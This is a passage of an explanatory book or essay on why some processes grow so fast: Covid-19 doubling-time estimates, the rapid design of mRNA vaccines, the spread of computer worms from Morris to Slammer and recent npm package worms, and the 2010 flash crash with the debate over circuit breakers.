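The first estimates for Wuhan put the doubling time at six to seven days and R at 2.2 to 2.7. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, argued that both figures greatly understated the danger. Some of the early estimates relied on cases counted before 4 January, when few doctors were looking for the disease. Others relied on the few infected people who had flown abroad. Sanche and colleagues instead used mobile phone data on travel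 within China and the dates when the first known infected travellers reached 26 other provinces. The more infected people there were in Wuhan, the sooner one would reach each province. This method gave a doubling time of 2.4 days, and a second method, based on daily case counts outside Wuhan's province of Hubei, gave nearly the same result.

Over thirty days, 100 infections would become about 2,500 if they doubled every six and a half days and about 410,000 if they doubled every two and a half.

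Other teams' estimates of the doubling time varied just as much. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* collected 11 studies with average doubling times from 2.3 to 7.4 days. Ferretti and colleagues used 5.0 days. *Super-spreading events initiated the exponential growth phase of COVID-19* found doubling times between 1.9 and 3.0 days during two-week periods early in the outbreaks in China, six European countries and New York State.

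Case counts can exaggerate growth because they also rise when laboratories do more tests. Deaths are harder to miss, and they support the faster estimates. Sanche and colleagues found that reported deaths in Hubei in late January grew by 22% to 27% a day, doubling about every three days. Even in their worst case, in which health officials outside Hubei got better at finding infections during January, the doubling time was 3.3 days. A doubling time close to three days therefore seems more likely than six or seven for the period before people took precautions.

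R was harder to estimate, because calculating it from the growth rate requires the generation time. Sanche and colleagues assumed an average of six to nine days between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infected, and estimated R at 5.7. If the generation time was five days, as Ferretti and colleagues found, the same growth rate implies an R of about 3.7. Ferretti and colleagues got 2.0, mainly because they started from a slower growth rate.

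The delay between infection and hospital admission made matters worse. Sanche and colleagues estimated that in early January people fell ill about four days after infection and went to hospital five and a half days after that. With a doubling time of 2.4 days, infections double about four times in that interval. By the time doctors counted new patients, the epidemic was about sixteen times larger than when those patients were infected.

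Britain had two months' more warning than Wuhan, but the government's emergency advisory group, SAGE, was still underestimating the epidemic's growth rate at its meetings of 16 and 18 March 2020. On 23 March SAGE put the doubling time for intensive-care patients at three to four days, and the government announced a lockdown that evening.

### How people changed R

Unlike the splitting of a uranium nucleus, the spread of an epidemic depends on how people react to it. People who hear of an epidemic stay at home, wash their hands or see a doctor sooner, and governments close schools and borders. R can therefore fall long before the susceptible people run out.

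Behaviour changed quickly in China. Reports that the virus could pass between people became public around 18 January. After that, the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from 5.5 days to 1.5 in Sanche and colleagues' case reports, most of which came from outside Hubei. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* found that doubling times grew longer between 20 January and 9 February, with estimates for the period ranging from 1.4 days in Hunan to 3.1 in Xinjiang.

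*Novel coronavirus 2019-nCoV (COVID-19)* estimated an R of 3.1 for Wuhan, which meant that control measures had to prevent about two-thirds of transmission to stop the epidemic from growing. With Ferretti and colleagues' estimate of 2.0, preventing half would be enough, but isolating people with symptoms would not achieve that. In their model, each infected person caused 0.9 infections before having symptoms and 0.8 afterwards, and the rest came from contaminated surroundings or from people who never had symptoms. Even if everyone had isolated as soon as they felt ill, R would have stayed at about 1.2, so Ferretti and colleagues proposed a phone app that would warn contacts at once.

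The effects of official policy are hard to separate from those of voluntary caution. For the first wave in the United States, *Heterogeneity in the Effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions During the First SARS-CoV2 Wave* estimated that the doubling time reached 24 days after forty days of the strictest policies. But in some regions, longer periods under those policies were associated with shorter doubling times, so the national figure is only weak evidence that the policies slowed the spread.

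The same difficulty underlies a dispute in Britain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concluded that locking down a week earlier would have saved many lives, and the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* gives the figure as 23,000 in England during the first wave. It also reports the inquiry's view that voluntary measures, taken early enough, might have made a lockdown unnecessary. Johnston's *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026) reports that two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, call the figure speculative modelling presented as fact. The figure does depend on what people would have done without an order. Still, if infections double every three to four days, a week's delay means roughly four times as many infections when the measures begin, so it would be surprising if the week had made little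 difference.

### A vaccine designed in days

The mRNA vaccines that eventually helped to control Covid-19 relied on a discovery made decades earlier. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from genes to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for making one protein of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In a lecture summary printed in *Abstracts of the 14th C1-inhibitor Deficiency and Angioedema Workshop* (2025), Katalin Karikó, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that made these vaccines possible, counted sixty years from the discovery of mRNA in 1961 to the first approved product.

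Researchers spent those years on several separate problems. In 1978 they got mRNA into mammalian cells, and the cells made the protein it encoded. A technique from 1984 let them make mRNA for any protein they chose. In 1990 a team injected mRNA into living animals and found the protein there too, but the body treated foreign mRNA as an infection and became inflamed. In 2005 Karikó and Drew Weissman avoided this reaction by changing one of the molecule's four building blocks. mRNA also breaks down quickly, so researchers had to enclose it in tiny fat particles to protect it. The first RNA medicine to use such particles was approved in 2018, according to *Advances in molecular adjuvants for nucleic acid vaccines*.

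By January 2020 most of the components of an mRNA vaccine were ready, and research on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target. Designing a vaccine for the new virus mainly meant writing a new sequence. The American company Moderna settled on its design within days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* reports that the first volunteer in the United States received the vaccine 64 days after the sequence became available. The large trials of the Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech vaccines began on 27 July and found them 94% to 95% effective. Regulators in Britain, Canada and the United States authorised the first mRNA vaccine in December.

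Designing the mRNA vaccine took only a few days because it drew on decades of earlier results, which can be used again. It wasn't a self-sustaining process, so it has no multiplication factor. A forecast made in 2019 from the field's record would have overestimated the design time by a factor of thousands. But a forecast for the whole job based on those few days would have been too short, since testing and manufacture took most of a year. A large trial has to wait until enough of its volunteers catch the disease in daily life, and a better design does little to shorten that wait. AI research may face the same kind of limit.

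Even this record pace was slow compared with the spread of the virus. An unchecked epidemic that doubles every three days would double 21 times in 64 days, and the one in the model city peaked on day 47. When the vaccines arrived in December, most people were still susceptible, largely because they had spent the year avoiding one another.

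## How did computer worms come to spread in minutes?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone having to open a file. Worms follow the same equations as epidemics but can spread far faster, because a newly infected computer can start sending out copies within a fraction of a second. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the computers worldwide that were vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

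### From self-copying machines to the Morris worm

Before any computer network existed, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. In lectures in the late 1940s, he described an automaton that carries a complete description of itself. It first follows the description to build a new machine. Then it copies the description into the new machine, which can then do the same. Von Neumann wanted to understand how living things reproduce and become more complex, and he had no practical use in mind.

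In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote a program called Creeper. It moved between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, and displayed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can". His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that left copies behind, then wrote another program, Reaper, to delete them. ARPANET then linked only a couple of dozen computers, so Creeper could not have reached many.

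John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to put such programs to use. Their 1982 paper described five "worms" that spread across idle office computers to do jobs such as posting announcements. A small worm they left running overnight malfunctioned, and in the morning they found about a hundred crashed machines around the building. They had built in an emergency command to stop it. According to Moore, Shannon and Brown in *Code-Red*, researchers later gave up on worms as tools because a malfunction could do so much damage.

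At 18:00 on 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a 99-line program onto the Internet. Copies piled up on the same machines until those machines could do nothing else. Six and a half hours after the release, Andy Sudduth, at Harvard, posted a warning: "There may be a virus loose on the Internet." The usual estimate is that the worm reached about a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected.

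The worms of the next dozen years did not spread widely, but the Internet meanwhile grew to more than a hundred million computers, many running the same few programs. By 2001 von Neumann's idea was over fifty years old, but as with fission before 1938, hardly anyone had been trying to make the fast process happen. The main thing missing had been a large network of similar machines.

### Code Red

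On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July. Two eEye engineers, Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret, received records of its attacks the next day and worked through the night to analyze it. The worm spread slowly because a programming error made its copies duplicate one another's attacks.

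On the morning of 19 July a version without the error began to spread. It was otherwise identical, but it infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. Moore and his co-authors counted them by watching a large block of unused Internet addresses, where any traffic was suspicious. Since they saw only a sample of the worm's attempts to spread, their count is a minimum.

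Engineers understood this worm after one night's work, five days before the fast outbreak, and the patch was already 23 days old when that outbreak began. The fast version stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to, not because of the response. By then its growth was already slowing as it ran out of vulnerable machines.

The usual figure for Code Red's doubling time is 37 minutes, but the curve Moore and colleagues fitted to the July outbreak implies about 26 minutes. Either is slow enough for a person to notice the outbreak and respond before it has grown much.

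### Slammer

The Slammer worm, which attacked Microsoft database software, started slightly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. Monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the real number was higher because a flaw in the worm hid some copies from any given monitor.

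| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast outbreak began | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Machines infected | At least 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Doubling time | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| Average time in which people would have had to remove each copy to stop the growth | 53 minutes | 12 seconds |

Slammer grew some 260 times as fast as Code Red, even though it had fewer machines to find, because each copy tried to infect other machines more often. A copy of Code Red made about 11 attempts a second because it spent most of its time waiting for replies from other computers. Slammer didn't wait for replies, so its copies were limited by the capacity of their network connections and averaged about 4,000 attempts a second early on.

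Starting from one machine and doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer should have reached 75,000 machines in 138 seconds, or 2.3 minutes. Sixteen doublings turn one machine into 65,536, so reaching 75,000 takes 16.2.

The example relies on a growth rate measured when the worm was still small, since a minute of growth at that rate turns one machine into only about 130. Moore and colleagues equate the doubling time of 8.5 seconds with each copy infecting seven machines a minute. That is right if every infection takes exactly 8.5 seconds, but if infections come at random moments, seven a minute means doubling about every six seconds. The number of attempts fits 8.5 seconds better than six. At 4,000 attempts a second, spread over the Internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy would find one of 75,000 vulnerable machines about every 14 seconds, and the number infected would double about every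 ten. With 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is quite possible, the doubling time would be 8.5 seconds.

The measured spread took longer than 2.3 minutes for two reasons. First, as the worm infected more machines, more of its attempts hit computers that already had it. In the standard model this adds only about half a minute to the time needed to reach 90%. Second, and more important, networks became congested. Slammer had escaped the limit that held back Code Red, but after about three minutes it was making 55 million attempts a second across the whole Internet, and that number stopped rising because many networks could carry no more. Unimpeded, about 14,000 copies could have produced that much traffic, and the worm eventually infected more than five times as many machines. The later copies mostly competed with the earlier ones for the same connections.

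The ten-minute figure is an upper limit. Most infections came in the first few minutes, but Moore and colleagues could not time them precisely, partly because their best monitor stopped recording for a while after two minutes and forty seconds.

### Too fast for people to respond

An outbreak shrinks if people clean or disconnect infected machines faster than those machines infect others. The bottom row of the table gives the average time they would have had to do this, calculated from the doubling times. A well-organised team could perhaps remove an infected machine within 53 minutes, but nobody could do it in 12 seconds.

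Administrators reacted quickly to Slammer, and within an hour many sites were blocking its traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise. This relieved the congested networks, but Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, conclude that it did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle and part of Bank of America's cash machine network.

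In 2002 Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver published an analysis of earlier worms, including Code Red, and warned that a better-designed one could reach most vulnerable machines in well under an hour, possibly in less than 15 minutes. Bradner (2003), in *Doing better than Andy*, recalls that they met some scepticism. Slammer then spread even faster than they had estimated. The theory had come first, as it had for the Chicago pile, but the people who understood worms had no control over when someone would release one, whereas Fermi's team could stop building whenever they liked.

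Moore and colleagues argued that defences would have to be automatic, since people could not respond to threats of this speed. But Bradner doubted that even automatic defences could act soon enough to make much difference once a well-designed attack had begun. On that view, protection depends on writing software with fewer flaws and installing patches promptly, before an attack begins.

### Unpatched machines as accumulated stock

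Slammer spread faster than earlier worms, using a flaw that was already known. David Litchfield, a security researcher, had found the flaw by July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before the flaw became public. For the next six months, anyone could have protected a machine by installing the patch. Slammer then took only minutes to infect the machines that were still unpatched.

Code Red shows more clearly how slowly the number of vulnerable machines falls. Each day from 24 July 2001, Moore and colleagues checked 10,000 randomly chosen infected machines to see whether their owners had patched them. Over the following week the patched number rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would start again on 1 August. It did, and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share increased quickly only after that, from 32% to 64%.

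Some owners probably didn't know they were at risk. The number of active infected machines rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Companies don't usually switch off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of these were office computers running web server software without their users' knowledge. Patching could also go wrong. Moore and Shannon (2001) note in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the worm infected Microsoft's update site and reinfected many machines while their owners were trying to patch them.

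For worms of this kind, the number of vulnerable machines affects the speed of spread as well as the final damage, because each copy finds targets less often when there are fewer of them. But patching some machines gives the owners of the rest hardly any extra time. If owners had patched half of the machines that Slammer could attack, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to 17, and the outbreak would still have been over before anyone could respond. To stretch the doubling time to an hour, they would have had to patch all but about 180 of the 75,000 machines.

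The same thing happened in May 2017, when the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

### Worms in software packages, 2025–2026

Programmers usually build software partly from ready-made packages, many of which they download from public registries such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. A package may depend on dozens of others, and build systems often fetch new versions automatically. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread through these packages. It stole the login credentials of developers who had installed an infected package and used them to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages.

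In early counts on 23 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported over 500 compromised packages (*Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem*, 2025), while its Singaporean counterpart, CSA, reported over 180 (*Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages*, 2025). The higher figure may count every infected version of a package separately.

New variants kept appearing. NCSC New Zealand's alert of 25 November 2025, *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem*, reported that a second wave had affected almost 500 packages and warned that this version could also delete a user's files. A wave in May 2026 hit more than 170 packages in two registries, according to *"Mini Shai-Hulud" Supply Chain Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI*, an advisory from Uganda's computer emergency team.

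A variant called ChainDrop followed on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it the next day, and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted over 1,300 infected versions. Two months later, *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) described a new case. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, and the number of infected computers must have been far smaller. Spread evenly over a month, that traffic comes to about 11 million downloads in four hours, and many of those would have fetched an older, clean version.

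Nobody seems to have measured the growth of these worms as carefully as Moore and colleagues measured Slammer's. The only figure for ChainDrop's speed comes from *Tracking Shai-Hulud*, on OffSeq's threat-listing site, which reports that the worm spread to over 400 packages within four hours. If that is right, the number of infected packages doubled every 28 minutes on average, assuming the worm started from one package, or every 46 minutes if it started from the eleven that CSA Singapore lists as notable. That is roughly Code Red's pace and hundreds of times slower than Slammer's. A package worm can't spread until a developer or a build system installs the infected version, and this wait makes up much of its generation time.

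People can now respond on a similar timescale. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks, only some of them worms, in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours before removal. Santos-Grueiro also found 17 waves in npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. In each wave, at least three packages were hit in quick succession, which is the pattern a worm would produce.

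Since removal takes hours, a short delay before installing anything new would give a good deal of protection. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, and a seven-day wait 40. Waiting lowers m because most malicious versions would be removed before anyone installed them. This assumes that someone still finds them while everyone else waits.

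GitHub, the company that runs npm, has built several such delays into its services. Since July 2026 its update tool, Dependabot, has waited three days by default before proposing a new version of a package. In June GitHub began blocking important npm accounts from publishing for 72 hours after their email address is changed, so that the real owner has time to notice a theft.

These delays are meant to stop package worms, which infect the machines of people who install an update too soon. But Code Red and Slammer infected machines whose owners had put off installing an update, and a rule that makes everyone wait for new versions could leave many machines unpatched again. GitHub therefore lets security updates through immediately.

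## Why do markets crash in minutes and take years to explain?

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained most of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation of this "flash crash", and the US government took five years to accuse a trader in London of helping to cause it. Economists still disagree about parts of the explanation, although the exchanges had recorded every trade.

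### How trading became fast

For most of the twentieth century, traders made deals face to face on an exchange floor. Computers took over gradually. Nasdaq began showing share prices on screens in 1971, and in 1976 the New York Stock Exchange started sending small orders to its floor electronically. By the 1980s, large investors were using "program trading" to buy or sell baskets of shares at once.

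Some of them also adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy that finance academics developed in the 1970s. Funds using it followed a computer model and sold stock-index futures as share prices fell, which limits the loss if only one fund does it. When many funds follow the same rule, their sales push prices down further, which leads all of them to sell again. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall, and a presidential commission documented heavy selling by portfolio insurers.

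How far prices fall seems to depend on the speed of selling as well as the amount. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2019) compares five crashes with a theory that predicts how far prices fall for a given quantity of sales. The 1987 crash was about as large as predicted. In 1929, when selling was slower, prices fell less than predicted. In 2010, and again three days after the 1987 crash, prices briefly fell further than predicted.

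In 1997 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced the E-mini, a futures contract that traded only electronically. Its value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and in May 2010 each contract was worth about $55,000. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that about 15 accounts did a third of all E-mini trading in the three days before the crash. These high-frequency traders used programs that could place or cancel an order within milliseconds, and they rarely held a contract for long. They did much of the work of traditional market makers, who buy from anyone who wants to sell and resell soon afterwards, but no rule required them to keep buying.

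### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the crash in a joint report. Share prices had already been falling that day because investors were worried about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk by more than half since the morning, so a large sale would move the price further than usual.

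At 2:32 an investment company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The staff report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. It had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using people as well as programs that took account of price.

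The economist Marron (2010) pointed out in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* that the 9% rule created a feedback loop. The program's sales raised trading volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. For the loop to sustain itself, each contract the program sold would have had to generate about eleven contracts of trading in the next minute, since 9% of eleven is about one. That could happen if buyers resold within seconds, but not if they kept what they bought.

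High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. With the program and other traders also selling, the price fell about 3% in four minutes.

These traders had good reason not to keep the contracts they bought. The smallest price move in an E-mini is worth $12.50, and a high-frequency trader may earn only about that much on a contract. A 3% fall costs the holder of one contract about $1,600, as much as the profit on some 130 such trades. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days studied, and slower market makers held at most 1,500. Together, the two groups could absorb less than a tenth of the 75,000 contracts for sale.

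By 2:45 high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The staff report compares this to a game of hot potato. The trading volume made the market look very active, but hardly anyone was buying contracts to hold.

Investors who might have bought at the lower price had mostly stopped trading. Many firms had set their programs to pause after an unusually large price move so a person could check what was happening. Some traders suspected an error in their data. Others worried that they had reached their own risk limits, or that an exchange would later cancel one half of a paired trade and leave them exposed on the other. These precautions left fewer buyers, so prices could fall further. At 2:45:28 buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 contracts,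 less than 1% of the morning's level.

At that moment the CME's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. This was a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. It paused trading if carrying out those orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, or about half a per cent. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction to find a starting price. Buyers came back, and by 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the plunge.

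Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at about $40 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later. The one-cent price came from a "stub quote", an offer to buy at a price so low that the firm posting it never expected anyone to accept. Market makers used stub quotes to meet a formal duty to post a price. Once the serious buyers had gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at stub quotes. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

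### The dispute over causes

As soon as the staff report came out, CME Group argued that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller made less than 5% of all sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. It also said that more than half of the seller's trades took place while prices were recovering. The staff report's figures support that last point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when trading paused.

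The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but its objection was a serious one. If this seller caused the crash, we would expect it to have been most prominent when prices were falling fastest. Its share of volume is misleading, though, because volume counts the same contract again each time traders pass it on. Net selling is a better measure. Kirilenko and colleagues found that between 2:32 and the pause, accounts that finished the day as large net sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than large net buyers bought. The program sold 35,000, slightly more than this gap. Its sales explain the excess selling, and the small capacity of the high-frequency traders explains why the steepest fall came several minutes later.

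Kirilenko and colleagues measured, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices. They found no significant change in this relationship as prices fell, compared with the previous three days, although many people blamed these traders for the crash. Slower market makers did change their behaviour.

High-frequency traders could still speed up a fall while behaving as usual, because they often sold just before the price dropped. Even on ordinary days, they made about 55% of the sales that used up the last buy orders at a given price, compared with 34% of all sales made against standing buy orders. The study doesn't independently support the staff report, because the report drew on an early version of it.

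The exchange's objection and the study of high-frequency traders both concern the E-mini, and neither explains why some shares traded for one cent. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* attributes part of the damage to a breakdown of arbitrage, which is buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is more expensive. Arbitrage normally connects buyers on one exchange with sellers on another. When arbitrageurs stop, a seller can reach only the buyers on one exchange. According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices on different exchanges had diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to collapse. This suggests that the breakdown contributed to the collapse, but arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because they saw trouble coming.

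In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The US government accused him of "spoofing", which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that his program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash. The program kept large sell orders a few price steps above the best available price and moved them more than 81,000 times, so hardly any resulted in a trade. These orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders on display.

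Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted contributing to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. But his program cancelled its orders at 2:40, shortly before the steep fall began. Those orders could have deterred buyers beforehand, but they were no longer in the market during the worst minutes.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They studied how E-mini prices moved after order imbalances at different distances from the current price, and found little or no effect from those as far away as his. Their results support the staff report's emphasis on the large sale in a nervous market. They could not rule out that some trading programs responded to distant orders, because nobody outside the firms knew how those programs worked. Their study still seems a better guide than Sarao's admission,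 since a defendant who settles a case has other reasons to agree with the government's account. When a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention in January 2020, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

### Why explanations took so long

The first official findings on the crash of 6 May 2010 came out on 18 May, and the full report on 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Gathering the records took up much of that time. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) noted that trades take microseconds but that collecting data about them was neither standardised nor fully automated. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build a single record of orders across all US stock exchanges, and brokers began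 reporting to it in 2020.

Better records would still have left some questions open, because economists can't rerun an afternoon of trading without the large sale. Fermi, by contrast, could add another layer to his pile and take another reading. Kirilenko and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2010, and the journal accepted it in June 2016.

Some fast failures are easy to explain because the whole cause lies inside one firm, where engineers can find it. In late July 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one. That server still held an old function that the firm had stopped using years before, and when the new system went into use on 1 August, it accidentally switched that function on. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460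 million. The SEC's later order describes the fault in detail.

A sudden move in US government bonds was harder to explain. On 15 October 2014, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond dropped 0.16 percentage points and recovered, a huge move for one of the world's most heavily traded investments. Five US agencies published a joint report nine months later and found no single cause. Traders had been placing smaller orders that morning, and many bought as yields fell, but there was no equivalent of the 2010 sale of 75,000 E-minis. A flash crash can therefore happen without a large seller, even if one was important in 2010.

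### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading after a large price move. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but none was triggered on 6 May 2010. The Dow was down about 9% at its lowest point, just short of the first limit of 10%. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have stopped trading, because that limit no longer applied after 2:30 p.m.

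The five-second pause in E-minis is uncertain evidence for short halts, because something else changed at nearly the same time. The pause came at the bottom of the crash, and CME Group credited it with giving buyers time to return. But reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, so some traders were looking at old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This made Aldrich and colleagues less sure that the pause caused the recovery, though they call their finding preliminary. Both changes may have helped. Prices might also have recovered without either, since they had already fallen far enough to attract buyers.

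In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. Under the original rule, exchanges halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (Rooney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). A later system also rejects trades outside a band around the recent price, which would have prevented sales at one cent.

Economists now had many halts to study instead of a single afternoon. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) used Nasdaq's order records to compare trading with and without a pause. They found that pauses tend to interrupt a price trend and help traders settle on a price, but do not calm the market afterwards. The rule also affected trading when no halt occurred, because traders behaved differently when they expected one.

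A trading halt can do harm when investors anticipate it. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days. On 7 January prices fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the fall reached 7% within a minute or two of trading resuming. Investors probably hurried to sell before they lost the chance. The two limits were so close together that reaching the first made the second look almost certain. The authorities suspended the system that evening.

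Halting one security can also make others harder to value. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. A fund's price depends on the prices of the shares it owns, so traders struggled to value funds while many of those shares were not trading.

The evidence supports short pauses that reopen with an auction, at least when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily missing. The evidence for closing a market for the day is weaker. A halt does little if investors have a lasting reason to sell. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, market-wide circuit breakers stopped US trading on four days, but share prices kept falling until later that month.

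### How a crash differs from a chain reaction

Aldrich and colleagues compare the market on 6 May to a physical system near a critical point, where any of millions of small actions might have started the collapse. Other researchers have tried to measure how close markets are to the threshold, using a model in which each price change temporarily makes further changes more likely. In this model, m is the average number of changes that one change directly triggers.

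In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette applied such a model to the E-mini. They estimated that m had risen from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. When m is 0.3, each change prompted by outside news results in an average of about 1.4 changes, including the first. When m is 0.7, the average is about 3.3. The rise fitted the common view that automation had made markets less stable.

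Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed the following year. They allowed a price change to have effects for much longer, and found that m stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. On their estimate, automation had mainly shortened T, the time between a price change and the changes it triggers. Both teams used data from the same contract, so their disagreement shows how much an estimate of m depends on the model. It also leaves open whether high-frequency trading made crashes more likely or only faster.

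Neither estimate could have predicted how far prices would fall on 6 May, because m in a market can change within seconds. It depends on how many buyers are present and what they expect others to do. The program that sold 9% of volume might have sold at a steady rate if its buyers had kept the contracts. In a bomb or an early epidemic, m stays nearly constant for many generations, so the growth rate in one generation is a good guide to the next, but the price record of 6 May shows no fixed doubling time.

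Automatic selling to repay loans looks more like a chain reaction, because each sale can lower the price enough to force the next borrower to sell. On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, and within about a day cryptocurrency exchanges had closed out more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. Even there, m depends on how much people have borrowed and at what price others will buy.

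The buy orders used up in a flash crash can return quickly, whereas split uranium nuclei don't re-form and people who recover from measles stay immune. On 6 May 2010, standing buy orders disappeared within minutes and came back almost as fast, because the companies were still worth about as much as before. The Dow finished the day down 3.2%. Accenture's shares briefly traded at one cent without harming the company, whereas withdrawals by depositors can ruin a bank that was sound that morning. Not all market crashes reverse this quickly. After the crash of October 1987, the Dow took nearly two years to return to its earlier peak.

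## Why do bank runs and revolutions start so suddenly?

A bank can collapse because its depositors expect it to, and a government can fall because people who tolerated it for years see others stop. In both cases, each person's choice depends on how many others have already acted. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling thought one model could describe bank runs, revolutions, jaywalking and applause. At about the same time, the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed a version that shows how little it can take to turn a quiet crowd into a riot.

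### Two nearly identical crowds

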